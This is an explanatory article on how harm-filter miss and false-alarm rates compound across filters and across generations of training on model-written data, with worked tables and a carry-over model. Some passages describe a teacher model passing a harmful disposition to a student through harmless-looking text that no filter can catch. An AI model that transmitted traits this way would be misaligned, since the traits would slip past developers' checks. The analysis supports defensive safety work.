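# How harm-filter errors compound when AI models are trained on model-generated data

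## Harm filters, their two kinds of error, and training on model output

A harm filter is a classifier, word list or judging model used to identify examples too harmful to train an AI model on. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use harm filters because a model learns to imitate the text it trains on, including any abuse, fraud scripts or weapon instructions. Filters let some harmful examples through and delete some harmless ones.

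A growing share of the text that developers filter comes from earlier models. A harmful answer that the filter misses can influence a model that will later generate training data itself. Whether such errors grow, persist or fade over several models depends on how often the filter errs, what other data the developers mix in, and how strongly the small amount of harmful text that remains affects a model.

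### Why developers train on model-written text

The supply of human-written text is limited. The public internet holds roughly 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of high-quality text, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the largest training sets already approach that figure. The chip maker NVIDIA trained the model described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) on 20 trillion tokens, and the largest component of the training data combined filtered web pages with synthetic (model-written) web text.

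Synthetic data is also cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate that one human-labelled example costs about $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers. Their synthetic examples cost between one and two cents each. They trained three open models on each kind of data at equal budgets. With synthetic data, most of the improvement came within the first few hundred dollars. Human data overtook it on a helpfulness task only at $13,000, and only for two of the three models. On summarisation, human data never caught up. The gains from synthetic data did level off early, which the researchers attribute to its quality, since a single small model had written all of it. Developers can also specify the style, difficulty and coverage of synthetic data, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

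### From prompt to student, and back again

A language model is trained in several stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a huge body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches it to imitate example answers by raising the probability it assigns to each answer given the prompt. Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. A common form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), trains the model to favor the chosen answer over the rejected one more strongly than a frozen copy of the model from before this stage does.

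Model-written text can enter at any of these stages, and the steps are much the same each time. Developers collect prompts, and an existing model, the teacher, writes the answers. A filter deletes the answers that look harmful, and a new model, the student, trains on the rest. The student may later become the teacher for another model. One round of writing, filtering and training is called a generation.

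*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's account of an earlier model, describes the steps leading up to the student's training. NVIDIA took safety prompts from four existing collections and added synthetic ones. It assigned each prompt a response policy, such as a brief refusal, a pointer to a helpline, or an answer to only the harmless part of the request. The pipeline then generated short reasoning about why the prompt might be unsafe, followed by a final answer in line with the policy. Finally, a content-moderation classifier removed any answer it flagged as unsafe, and NVIDIA used the remaining data for SFT.

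That last check is useful even when the teacher has had safety training. *GR-SAP* (2026) found hazardous answers in synthetic safety data drawn from such models, using a guardrail model, which screens text for unsafe content, to identify them. Rewriting these answers as refusals produced a safer student than deleting them, though this can only fix the answers that the guardrail catches.

Some pipelines filter mainly for problems other than harm. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on about 2.3 million SFT prompts with answers largely from other developers' models. The paper lists filters on this data for unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, repetition, irrelevant topics and other faults, but not for harm as such.

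In the same model family, a student later became a teacher when OLMo 2 generated some of the data used to train its successor, Olmo 3, to handle long documents. NVIDIA completed this loop faster with Nemotron 3 Ultra. It trained specialist teachers, used them to improve the student, trained new teachers starting from the improved student, and then trained the student again. The loop can also form unintentionally because, as *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) points out, the output of models in public use may end up in later training data.

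### Model collapse

Model collapse, a better-known hazard, is the loss of quality and variety when developers repeatedly train models on model output without enough fresh data. It can occur even when none of the text is harmful. Each model learns from a finite sample of its predecessor's output. Rare kinds of text drop out of that sample, so the model cannot learn them.

How much models degrade depends heavily on what developers do with the old data. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) distinguishes "replace" training, in which each model learns only from the newest output, from "accumulate" training, in which new output is added to all earlier data. Replace training can degrade models without limit. The survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse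 and that recovery afterwards is nearly impossible.

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) proved that models need not collapse if every round adds fresh real data and keeps the old data. Under fairly mild assumptions, the distance between the model's output and the true distribution then shrinks after t rounds at least as fast as t^(−min(p, α)), apart from a logarithmic factor when p and α are equal. Here p is the rate at which the learning method improves on clean data, and α is the fraction of real data in each round. It also follows that if the real data carry a constant bias, the models converge on the biased distribution. A steady supply of fresh data can therefore prevent collapse but still perpetuate harmful material, if every new batch contains the same kind of material.

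### Two error rates and what they leave behind

Six quantities describe a single pass through a filter.

- The harmful share, h, is the fraction of examples that are harmful before filtering.
- The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful examples that the filter lets through. Other names for it are the false-negative rate and 1 minus recall.
- Recall is the share of harmful examples that the filter catches, 1 − m.
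- The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of harmless examples that the filter deletes, also known as the false-positive rate.
- Precision is the share of deleted examples that really were harmful.
- The residue, r, is the fraction of examples that are harmful after filtering.

The error rate m is a fraction of the harmful examples, and f is a fraction of the harmless ones. Precision and the residue also depend on how common harmful examples were before filtering.

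The residue follows from counting. Out of N examples, hN are harmful, and the filter lets hmN of them through. The other (1 − h)N are harmless, and (1 − h)(1 − f)N of those survive. Dividing the surviving harmful examples by all the survivors, N cancels:

r = hm / (hm + (1 − h)(1 − f))

Suppose a teacher model has written 10 million answers, of which 0.5% are harmful, and the filter misses 5% of the harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones.

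| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 9,950,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Deleted | 47,500 | 199,000 | 246,500 |
| Kept | 2,500 | 9,751,000 | 9,753,500 |

After filtering, 2,500 of the remaining 9,753,500 answers are harmful, or about 0.026%, down from one in 200 to roughly one in 3,900. But the filter's precision is only about 19%. Of the 246,500 answers it deleted, 47,500 were harmful, so about four out of five deletions were mistakes.

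The precision is low because there are 199 harmless answers for every harmful one, not because the filter is bad. Even 2% of the harmless answers is far more than 95% of the harmful ones. If half of the answers had been harmful, the same filter would have had a precision of about 98%. *SITO* (Tuzhykov, 2026), a commissioned test of a commercial text-safety service, calls this the base-rate problem. On English messages about social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), the service flagged 92.5% of the harmful messages and 4.3% of the harmless ones. About half of the test messages were harmful, and 95.7% of the flags were correct. If one message in a hundred had been harmful, the same two rates would have made only about 18% of the flags correct.

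Rearranging the formula shows what each error does to the data that remain:

r / (1 − r) = h / (1 − h) × m / (1 − f)

The filter multiplies the odds that an example is harmful by m / (1 − f), which in the worked example is 0.05 / 0.98, or about one twentieth. Halving the miss rate would roughly halve the share of harmful examples that remain, but halving the false-alarm rate would hardly change it, since 1 − f would move only from 0.98 to 0.99. The main effect of false alarms is to remove usable data. Replacing the 199,000 lost answers would cost about $2,000, at the price of about one cent per synthetic example that Banerjee and colleagues report for their helpfulness data.

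False alarms also cause losses beyond money, because they fall unevenly across kinds of text. In Tuzhykov's test, they hit harmless messages that closely resembled harmful ones or dealt with the same topic, but none of the unrelated everyday messages. Misses were also uneven. Across all languages, the service caught 95.1% of messages from perpetrators but 63.6% of third-party reports of ongoing harm, though the test did not use the setting meant for such reports. Any single value of m or f is therefore an average over very different kinds of text.

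### Moving the threshold

Many filters give each text a score, and the developer chooses the threshold at which to delete. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also deletes more harmless text. The table below shows one filter applied to the same 10 million answers at three possible thresholds. The middle row is the example above, and the error rates in the other two rows are invented for illustration.

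| Threshold | m | f | Harmful answers kept | Harmless answers deleted | Residue | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 10% | 500 | 995,000 | 0.006% | 5% |
| Middle | 5% | 2% | 2,500 | 199,000 | 0.026% | 19% |
| High | 20% | 0.5% | 10,000 | 49,750 | 0.10% | 45% |

The filter setting that produces the cleanest data has by far the worst precision. A team whose staff must read every flagged item would probably refuse it, but a developer who can generate replacements cheaply might accept it, at least if the student doesn't need the deleted text.

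The trade-off is less steep when the scores separate harmful from harmless text well. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) presents a classifier that reviews logged conversations and scores each message on 14 categories of harm. When each model tested could flag at most 5% of safe items, the classifier caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model given the same written policy, caught 46.6%. At their default settings, the two had almost equal scores on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. Scores from reasoning models like DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cluster near 0 or 1, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging harmless items also misses many harmful ones. Results at one threshold may therefore be a poor guide to results at another. Ovalle and colleagues advise teams to set their thresholds using a labelled sample of their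 own conversations, where false alarms may be more or less common than on a benchmark.

### Three meanings of "compound"

When people say that filter errors compound, they may mean any of three things.

Errors can add up across the filters within one pipeline. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Writer, describes a fully synthetic fine-tuning set that had to pass structural checks, a model that verified whether the task had succeeded, and a panel of two judging models. Each extra filter can catch more bad examples but can also discard more good ones, and the combined error depends on whether the filters make the same mistakes.

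Errors can also build up across generations. A student trained on the residue may write some harmful answers, the next filter misses some of those, and the next student trains on them. The harmful share h then depends on what the previous filter let through, so it is no longer fixed.

Finally, errors can compound in the trained model's behavior, where the damage may be out of proportion to the harmful data the filter missed, and may appear even when it missed none. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) warns that a disposition in the model that writes the data can survive filtering that one would expect to catch it. The filter need not have misjudged any example, because the disposition is passed on through text that shows no harmful content.

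In *No Safe Dose* (2026), filtering the pretraining images made image generators safer, but they still produced some unsafe output even when every image that any judge found suspicious had been removed. The evidence suggests that the models could compose unsafe pictures from individually safe ones. Further training on only safe images then raised the rate of unsafe output in every condition, possibly because the models had become more capable and their pictures more realistic.

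## How databases carry errors from one step to the next

Companies' data pipelines passed errors from one step to the next long before anyone trained a language model. A billing system, for instance, combines customer records, prices and payments into a statement, and a mistake in any of them can end up in the total. *Data Quality* (Batini and Scannapieca, 2006) traces research on such problems to three fields. Statisticians studied duplicate records in the late 1960s, management researchers began studying how to control data production in the early 1980s, and computer scientists followed about ten years later.

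The management researchers borrowed their ideas from factories, where inspectors make the same two kinds of error as a harm filter. An inspector can accept a faulty part (a miss) or reject a good one (a false alarm).

### From factory inspectors to data flows

Ballou and Pazer (1982), in *The Impact of Inspector Fallibility on the Inspection Policy*, modelled a production line with n consecutive stages and looked for the placement of inspection stations that gave the lowest cost per good unit accepted by the customer. Some inspectors were "predictable", with known and constant error rates. Others were "erratic", with performance that varied at random. Under certain conditions, the level of the predictable error rates strongly affected the number of stations, their placement and the cost. The variability of an inspector's performance had little effect.

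Three years later the same two researchers, Ballou and Pazer (1985), applied this thinking to data in *Modeling Data and Process Quality in Multi-Input, Multi-Output Information Systems*. Their model starts from a data-flow diagram, which shows which inputs enter each processing step and where each result goes next. One set of functions describes the errors in the inputs, and another describes the errors that the processing steps introduce. An algorithm then works through the diagram recursively, treating errors in one step's output as input errors for the next, and produces an expression for how large the error in a chosen output could be. An analyst can use these expressions to compare how different quality checks would affect that output.

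A step can enlarge or shrink an error. Suppose a branch of a company records revenue of $1,050,000 when the true figure is $1,000,000, and correctly records costs of $900,000. Its profit is then recorded as $150,000 instead of $100,000, so a 5% error has become a 50% error. If the next step adds this profit to those of nine other branches, each correctly recorded as $100,000, the total is $1,050,000 instead of $1,000,000, and the error is back to 5%.

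### Quality scores in an "information factory"

*Modeling Information Manufacturing Systems to Determine Information Product Quality* (Ballou, Wang and colleagues, 1998) extended the approach to whole information systems. In its model, data come from vendors, pass through processing, storage and quality-control blocks, and reach customers as finished products. The model tracks cost, timeliness and quality, with quality scored from 0 (intolerable) to 1 (no problems).

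Storing data doesn't change its quality score. For a processing step, the model combines two numbers, the data component (DC) and processing effectiveness (PE). DC is the average of the inputs' quality scores, weighted by each input's size and by how strongly the output depends on it. If a step subtracts 10, with quality 0.5, from 1,000, with quality 0.9, DC is about 0.90 because the lower-quality figure barely affects the result. PE is 1 if the step never introduces errors and 0 if it ruins the output completely.

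In the 1994 working-paper version, Ballou, Wang and colleagues (1994) suggest a formula that gives 1 only when both numbers are 1, gives 0 when either is 0, and gives their common value when they are equal. The geometric mean has these properties:

output quality = √(DC × PE)

The formula can also, oddly, score an output higher than the data it came from. With inputs of quality 0.64 and flawless processing, the output would score 0.8. The researchers do not insist on any particular formula, and their worked example uses simpler rules based on judgement.

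A checking step closes part of the gap between the current score and a perfect one. If g is the share of the gap that remains, then:

output quality = 1 − g × (1 − input quality)

Here g has a role similar to that of the miss rate m. In the example, a piece of data with a poor initial score goes through three checks and three processing steps.

| Step | Rule | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | | 0.50 |
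| First check | Half the gap remains | 0.75 |
| Combine with data of quality 0.70 | Average | 0.725 |
| Second check | A quarter of the gap remains | 0.931 |
| Combine with data of quality 0.80 | Average, then square | 0.749 |
| Third check | A quarter of the gap remains | 0.937 |
| Combine with data of quality 0.90 and 0.915 | Average, then square | 0.842 |

The second check raises the score to 0.931, but the next processing step undoes most of that gain. A check therefore does not guarantee good quality in later steps, which can add poorer data or introduce new errors. The scores are not error rates, so a final score of 0.842 does not mean that 84.2% of the output is correct.

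Removing the third check lowers the final score to 0.731, but it also saves money and delivers the products sooner. In this example, the total net value to customers more than doubles. Ballou and colleagues caution, citing earlier work, that dropping a check can do harm when the quality of the incoming material varies a lot.

In the checking formula, a check can only improve the data, so there is no term for false alarms. The researchers describe a more detailed version in which a check splits the data into apparently good and suspect streams. An analyst who knows both error rates and the original share of defects can calculate what each stream contains. The residue r is calculated the same way, but the researchers chose not to model at this level of detail.

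### Accuracy and completeness of a query result

A relational database stores data in tables, with a record in each row and an attribute, such as a surname or city, in each column. A query builds a new table from the stored ones. Parssian, Sarkar and Jacob (2004), in *Assessing Data Quality for Information Products*, derived the quality of the new table from the quality of the stored tables for three basic operations:

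- Selection keeps the rows that meet a condition.
- Projection keeps some of the columns.
- The Cartesian product pairs every row of one table with every row of another.

The method compares the stored table with an ideal one that describes the world correctly. A stored record is accurate if all its values are right, inaccurate if it belongs in the table but has a wrong or missing value, and a mismember if it does not belong in the table. Records that belong in the table but are absent from it form the incomplete set.

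Batini and Scannapieca give an example in which a table should list four professors. The stored table has four rows. Two are correct, one has the wrong first name, and one describes a person who should not be listed. The fourth professor is missing. Accuracy is the share of stored records that are accurate, here two out of four, or 50%. Completeness is the share of required records that are present, even if they contain errors, here three out of four, or 75%.

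Accuracy and completeness also apply to a filtered training set if we treat the full set of harmless examples as the ideal table. Harmful examples the filter missed are mismembers, and harmless examples it deleted make up the incomplete set. If the data has no other faults, accuracy is 1 − r and completeness is 1 − f.

The calculations for queries assume that errors are spread evenly over the records and that errors in different columns are independent. For the Cartesian product, a combined row is accurate only if both of its halves are, so the accuracies multiply:

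accuracy of the product = accuracy of table 1 × accuracy of table 2

If two tables are each 90% accurate, their Cartesian product is 81% accurate. If 8% of each table's rows are inaccurate and another 2% are mismembers (rows that don't belong in the table), then about 15% of the product's rows are inaccurate and 4% are mismembers. A single mismember also corrupts every row built from it, so one error can be copied into a very large number of rows.

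Projection, which keeps only some of a table's columns, can instead reduce the share of rows that contain errors. If a table has ten columns and 1% of the values in each are wrong, about 90% of its rows are entirely correct (0.99 to the power 10). If a query keeps only two of the columns, about 98% of the resulting rows are entirely correct, because most of the errors were in the columns it dropped. The effect is harder to analyse when the query also drops the column that identifies each record, because rows that now look the same may merge.

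### Selection when the condition contains errors

A filter is a selection, and its effect on accuracy depends on whether the errors affect the condition it tests. If errors are spread evenly and a query keeps all customers with an account number above 5,000, the result should be about as accurate as the original table. Its accuracy can differ from the table's when the query relies on a column that is sometimes wrong.

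Suppose a table lists 10,000 customers, of whom 500 have closed their accounts. A column marks each account as open or closed, and the mark is wrong for 4% of each group.

| | Really closed | Really open | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked closed | 480 | 380 | 860 |
| Marked open | 20 | 9,120 | 9,140 |

A query for closed accounts returns 860 customers, but only 480 of them have closed accounts, so the result is about 56% accurate. A query for open accounts returns 9,140 customers and is 99.8% accurate. Both results are 96% complete. The quality of a result therefore depends on both the query and the table, so an overall figure such as "96% of the marks are correct" is not enough to predict it.

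Filtering training data is like the second query, except that "harmless" replaces "open" and a classifier filled in the column. The deleted examples correspond to the first query.

Counting rows directly is safer here than using the original formulas. In *Reassessing Data Quality for Information Products*, Dey and Kumar (2010) found that some of the 2004 results for selection are not always correct and published corrections, though they still considered the method quite useful in practice.

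A related problem arises when the condition depends on an estimated number, as in a filter with a threshold. Götz and Koch, who studied databases that store probabilities, point out that a selection can wrongly keep or drop a record even when the estimate is very close to the true value. If a filter deletes everything with a score of at least 0.50, it should delete an example with a true score of 0.505, but an error of 0.01 can lower the score to 0.495 and keep the example in the data. Later steps that see only the selected data cannot recover the lost detail.

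### Filters in series

Factories often respond to unreliable inspection by inspecting again. *Impact of inspection errors on performance measures* (1996) found that accepting bad items and rejecting good ones still had a considerable effect on performance in plans with repeated inspection. Both kinds of error can also persist when data passes through a harm filter more than once.

Suppose each example has to pass k filters, and any one of them can delete it. The first filter lets through a share m₁ of the harmful examples. The second lets through some share of those, and so on. The share that survives all k filters is the product

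m₁ × m₂ × … × mₖ

where each rate after the first applies only to the harmful examples that all the earlier filters missed. This may differ greatly from the filter's miss rate on the original data.

If the filters make their mistakes independently, the two rates are the same. Together, k equally good filters then let through a share mᵏ of the harmful text. A harmless example has to avoid a false alarm k times, so the filters keep a share (1 − f)ᵏ of the harmless text. The odds that a remaining example is harmful are multiplied by (m / (1 − f))ᵏ.

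If two filters each miss 10% of harmful answers and their errors are independent, 1% get past both. If the second filter misses half of what the first one missed, 5% get past both. The table below uses the earlier example's 10 million answers, of which 0.5% are harmful, but with m = 10% and f = 2%. In the dependent case, every filter after the first misses half of the harmful answers that reach it. False alarms are independent in both cases.

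| Filters | Harmful answers kept, independent misses | Harmful answers kept, dependent misses | Harmless answers deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 199,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 2,500 | 394,020 |
| 3 | 50 | 1,250 | about 585,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 625 | about 772,000 |

Four filters with these shared blind spots leave more harmful text than two independent ones and delete almost twice as much harmless text. Filters delete less harmless text when they share false alarms. If they all wrongly flag the same 2% of harmless answers, adding filters doesn't delete any more of them.

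The individual miss rates of two filters give only a range for their combined miss rate. Batini and Scannapieca describe a rule for merging two incomplete lists of the same population. The merged list is at least as complete as the better of the two, and if the lists do not overlap, its completeness is the sum of theirs. The harmful examples that two filters catch are two such lists. If each list contains 90% of the harmful examples, the merged list contains between 90% and 100%, so the filters together miss between 0% and 10%. Developers have to test the filters together on the same harmful examples to find out where in this range a pipeline falls.

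Filters with nothing in common in their design can still share mistakes, because some harmful text is harder to recognise. Suppose two filters each miss 70% of the hardest tenth of the harmful examples and 3.3% of the rest, so each misses 10% overall. If their errors are independent within each group, 49% of the hard examples and about 0.1% of the others get past both filters, or 5% of all harmful examples. This is the dependent case above, and most of the harmful examples that remain are hard to recognise. In Tuzhykov's test, misses were unevenly spread in a similar but milder way, with more on third-party reports than on messages from perpetrators. There is also evidence that AI judges tend to share mistakes, so multiplying their separate miss rates is likely to give too low a figure.

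Variation over time can have the same effect. An inspector who misses 20% of faulty parts on half of all days and none on the others misses 10% on average, the same as an inspector who misses 10% every day. But if each inspector checks every part twice on the same day, and errors within a day are independent, the first misses 2% of faulty parts on both checks and the second only 1%. The finding that variability hardly matters may therefore not apply when repeated checks share the same good and bad days.

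The error rates also depend on how a pipeline combines the filters' outputs. If it deletes an example only when two independent filters both flag it, the false-alarm rate falls from 2% to 0.04%, but the miss rate rises from 10% to 19%.

### Where the comparison with databases fails

A database copies a wrong record unchanged. If 20 closed accounts are marked open by mistake, a list of open accounts will include them, and so will a report based on that list. Once someone corrects the marks and runs the query again, the 20 accounts no longer appear.

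A model generalises from the harmful examples that a filter missed and writes new ones. It may produce harmful answers on subjects that none of those examples mentioned. It can produce any number of these answers, but may produce very few if the harmless examples outweigh the harmful ones in training. Deleting the original examples does not undo their effect on a model that has already trained on them.

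The carry-over factor, a, is the amount of harmful output that the next model produces per unit of residue in its training data. Plain copying gives a = 1, but training a model can give a higher or lower value, which filter error rates alone do not determine. In the terms of the 1985 model, training is a processing step with an unknown error function.

Filters in series can only reduce the number of harmful examples, because nothing adds new examples between them. In a retraining loop, a model generates a new dataset between filters, so the number can rise again.

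## What an imperfect filter does in a repeated training loop

In a repeated training loop, a filter's past mistakes affect the data it has to judge next. Most mathematical work on such loops deals with examples that are inaccurate or unrealistic rather than harmful. Some of its most reassuring results depend on assumptions that don't fit harmful content well.

### Separating real text from synthetic text

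*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) analyses a very simple language model, which estimates the probability of each next token in a given context by counting how often that token follows the context in the training data. In each round, a share α of the data is fresh real text, and the previous round's model wrote the rest. The new model trains on all of it, with no labels to show which text is real.

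The risk R is the expected squared distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones. If round t has n_t training examples, then:

R_t = (n₀ / n_t) × R₀ + ((n_t − 1) / n_t) × (1 − α_t)² × R_{t−1}

The first term is new error, which arises because every round uses a finite sample. The second is error inherited from the previous model, diluted by the real text. If n and α stay the same in every round, the risk settles at:

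R_∞ = R₀ / (1 − ((n − 1) / n) × (1 − α)²)

With only real text, the risk stays at R₀. With no fresh real text, it rises to n × R₀, which is as bad as an estimate from a single example. If the dataset keeps growing, any constant share of real text brings the risk to zero. Even a share that shrinks in proportion to 1/t is enough if the dataset grows in proportion to t².

Bakshi and Chakraborty then add a classifier that tries to keep real text and remove synthetic text. It wrongly rejects a share e₁ of the real text and wrongly accepts a share e₂ of the synthetic text. The share of real text after filtering is:

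α′ = α(1 − e₁) / (α(1 − e₁) + (1 − α)e₂)

This formula comes from the same counting as the residue r, with e₁ replacing the false-alarm rate f and e₂ replacing the miss rate m. The denominator is the fraction of the dataset that survives.

Suppose 10% of the text is real, and the classifier rejects 5% of the real text and accepts 20% of the synthetic text. Filtering raises the real share to about 35% but leaves only 27.5% of the dataset. The table gives the long-run risk for large n.

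| | Real share | Dataset size | Long-run risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10% | n | 5.3 × R₀ |
| Filter, then top up to the old size | 35% | n | 1.7 × R₀ |
| Filter, no top-up | 35% | 0.275n | 6.4 × R₀ |
| Perfect filter, no top-up | 100% | 0.1n | 10 × R₀ |

Without a top-up, filtering makes the model worse, and a perfect filter does the most damage. The synthetic text contains information that models learned from real text in earlier rounds, and a perfect filter discards all of it.

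Topping up means collecting more of the same mixture and filtering that too. It takes about 3.6 times as much raw text, including 3.6 times as much real text, so the lower risk is not all due to the filter. Training on all that raw text without a filter would reduce the risk further, to about 1.4 × R₀. In this model, training on all the raw text gives a lower risk than topping up with any filter that raises the real share. Filtering saves computing power here, but it does not make better use of the available text.

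That conclusion depends on the kind of error in the synthetic text. The previous model's random mistakes have no consistent direction, so more data can average them out, but harmful answers do not cancel each other out.

### A limit on telling real from synthetic

A classifier can separate two kinds of text only as far as they differ. Bakshi and Chakraborty give the limit as:

e₁ + e₂ ≥ 1 − TV

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the true distribution and the model's distribution assign to the same set of outcomes. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

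The two error rates in the example add up to 25%, so such a classifier can exist only if the distance is at least 0.75, which would require a very poor model. If a better model reduced the distance to 0.3, a classifier that still rejected 5% of the real text would have to accept at least 65% of the synthetic text, and would raise the real share from 10% to at most 14%. At a distance of zero, no classifier can do better than discarding text at random.

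The limit applies to one observation at a time, which in this model is a single token. A classifier that reads a whole document has more evidence.

A harm filter has a different task. Instructions for a fraud differ from a cake recipe however well the model writes, so a better model does not necessarily make the filter's job impossible. But the limit matters if a teacher has a harmful tendency and its harmless-looking answers are distributed almost exactly like a safe teacher's. No filter can then reliably tell the two sets of answers apart by reading them.

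### The harmful share over generations

A simple model can follow harm through the loop. It combines quantities defined earlier and does not come from a published study. The harmful share in the next generation has three parts:

- The fresh inflow, b, is the share of harmful answers that the next model would write even if its teacher had written none. They may result from its pretraining data, for instance, or from prompts that invite harmful answers.
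- The visible carry-over is a × r, the carry-over factor times the residue that the filter left in the training data.
- The hidden carry-over is c × h, the part of the teacher's harmful tendency that reaches the student through examples showing no harmful content.

Together:

next h = b + a × r + c × h

If h is small, nearly all the examples are harmless, and the residue is approximately hm / (1 − f). Substituting this gives:

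next h = b + h × (am / (1 − f) + c)

Call the expression in brackets q. It is the number of harmful answers in the next generation for each harmful answer in this one, leaving aside the fresh inflow. If q is below 1, each generation passes on less harm than it received, and the harmful share settles at:

b / (1 − q)

The distance from this level shrinks by a factor of q each generation. If q is exactly 1, the harmful share rises by b each generation. If q is above 1, the share rises by more each generation until h is no longer small and the approximation fails.

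The table compares three carry-over factors for a filter with m = 10% and f = 2%, assuming no hidden carry-over. The fresh inflow and the first model's harmful share are both 0.1%.

| | a = 1 | a = 5 | a = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | 0.10 | 0.51 | 1.22 |
| Harmful share, generation 1 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |
| Generation 2 | 0.110% | 0.151% | 0.222% |
| Generation 5 | 0.111% | 0.197% | 0.781% |
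| Generation 10 | 0.111% | 0.204% | 2.93% |
| Long run | 0.111% | 0.204% | keeps growing |

A filter that is more than adequate in one loop can therefore fail in another. If a = 1, cutting the miss rate from 10% to 5% lowers the long-run harmful share only from 0.111% to 0.105%. If a = 12, the same cut stops the harmful share from growing, and it settles at about 0.26%.

Setting q below 1 and solving for m gives the largest miss rate that the loop can tolerate:

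m < (1 − c)(1 − f) / a

With f = 2% and c = 0, the limit on the miss rate is 98% for a = 1, 19.6% for a = 5 and 8.2% for a = 12. A developer would need to stay well below this limit, because the approximation slightly underestimates the residue r at each step. With a = 12 and a miss rate of 8%, just under the limit, the approximation predicts that the harmful share will settle at 4.9%, but under the exact formula it never settles.

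Hidden carry-over tightens the limit on the miss rate. It also keeps the harmful share from settling below b / (1 − c), even if the filter misses nothing. If c = 0.9, that minimum is ten times the fresh inflow. If c reaches 1, the right-hand side of the inequality is zero, so no miss rate is low enough, and the harmful share would rise by b in every generation even with a perfect filter.

The outcome depends at least as much on a and c as on the filter. Researchers can estimate a by training models on known amounts of harmful text. They can estimate c by removing every visible sign of a trait from the training data and measuring how much of the trait the student model still acquires.

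### What the model assumes

The calculation depends on several simplifications:

- Harmful answers are rare, so the approximation for the residue holds.
- The carry-over factor is the same at every level of residue. In practice, a few harmful examples might have no effect, or a small number might have almost as much effect as a large one.
- Visible and hidden carry-over simply add up.
- The fresh inflow, the two error rates and both carry-over values stay the same in every generation.
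- All training examples come from the previous model. If half of them came from a clean source instead, both kinds of carry-over would probably be weaker.
- The student inherits harm only through the data. A developer who continues training the old model, rather than starting from a clean one, may also preserve harmful behavior in its parameters.
- One number describes all harmful text.

The last of these can hide a serious problem. Take the earlier example of a filter that misses 10% of harmful answers overall but 70% of the hardest tenth. About 70% of the harmful answers that get through are hard ones. If each student's harmful answers have the same mix as those it was trained on, the filter will miss about 50% in the next round and about 69% in the round after that. The filter's accuracy on each kind of text has not changed, but it misses more because the loop has selected the kind it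 is bad at recognising.

When each kind of harm mainly reproduces itself, each has its own value of q. With a = 5 and f = 2%, q is about 3.6 for the hard kind, so that kind grows even while the total still looks stable. Calculating q from the average miss rate hides this growth, because it gives 0.51, which is below 1 and looks safe. The fresh inflow keeps adding harmful answers that are easy to recognise, which slows the change in the mix but does not bring the hard kind's q below 1.

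### How good a verifier has to be

Researchers who study training on checked synthetic data usually use "verifier" to mean any imperfect judge that accepts or rejects model-written examples before training. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) derived a condition for how good the verifier has to be in *Beyond Model Collapse*. In their theory, a generator sorts examples into two classes and mislabels a share p of them. The verifier keeps a share φ of the correctly labeled examples and a share ψ of the mislabeled ones. A new classifier then trains on what remains.

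With unlimited data, the result changes abruptly at the breakdown point:

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The new classifier matches the best possible one on every example if p is below p*, and gets every example wrong if p is above p*. The condition p < p* is the same as (1 − p)φ > pψ, so right labels only need to outnumber wrong ones after filtering.

For a verifier that keeps 98% of right labels and 10% of wrong ones, p* is about 0.91, so a classifier trained on the labels it keeps could still learn the right answers from a generator that was wrong 90% of the time. A harm filter with the same rates (f = 2%, m = 10%) doesn't guarantee a harmless language model, because a language model learns to reproduce a range of answers, while a classifier can learn the majority answer and ignore the rest. If 40% of a language model's training answers are harmful, it will probably write many harmful answers.

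The experiments concern a single round of retraining and measure quality. In the first, Feng and colleagues trained a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind modern language models, to find the eigenvalues of a five-by-five matrix, a set of numbers that describe how the matrix stretches space. They used 200,000 training examples. When the model chose the most probable token at each step, its answer was within 1% of the correct one for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was that accurate in 60.4% of cases. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced a good answer and failed to pick it out.

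The researchers then trained new models on up to 10 million synthetic answers, 50 times the size of the original training set. Without a verifier, even the largest set produced a model worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. They also tested verifiers that kept every right answer and a chosen share of the wrong ones. At the largest data size, the new model overtook the generator when p* reached about 0.65, when the verifier still kept about 54% of the wrong answers.

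In the second experiment, Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, learned to summarise news from 12.5% of a collection with 307,000 training articles. It then wrote summaries for all the articles, and three different methods selected which ones to train on:

- An ideal selector compared each summary with one written by a professional and kept those that shared the most words with it. Training on the best 12.5% gave a better model than training on the entire collection of human summaries.
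- Llama-2 kept the summaries to which it assigned the highest probability. The resulting model was better than the generator.
- Llama-3, a newer model that had also learned the task, selected summaries in the same way. The result was about as good as choosing at random.

Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2 but was worse at judging Llama-2's summaries. The calculated values of p* matched this ranking of the two judges. A stronger model is therefore not necessarily a better filter, and a developer should measure a harm filter's error rates on answers from the same teacher model whose answers it will screen.

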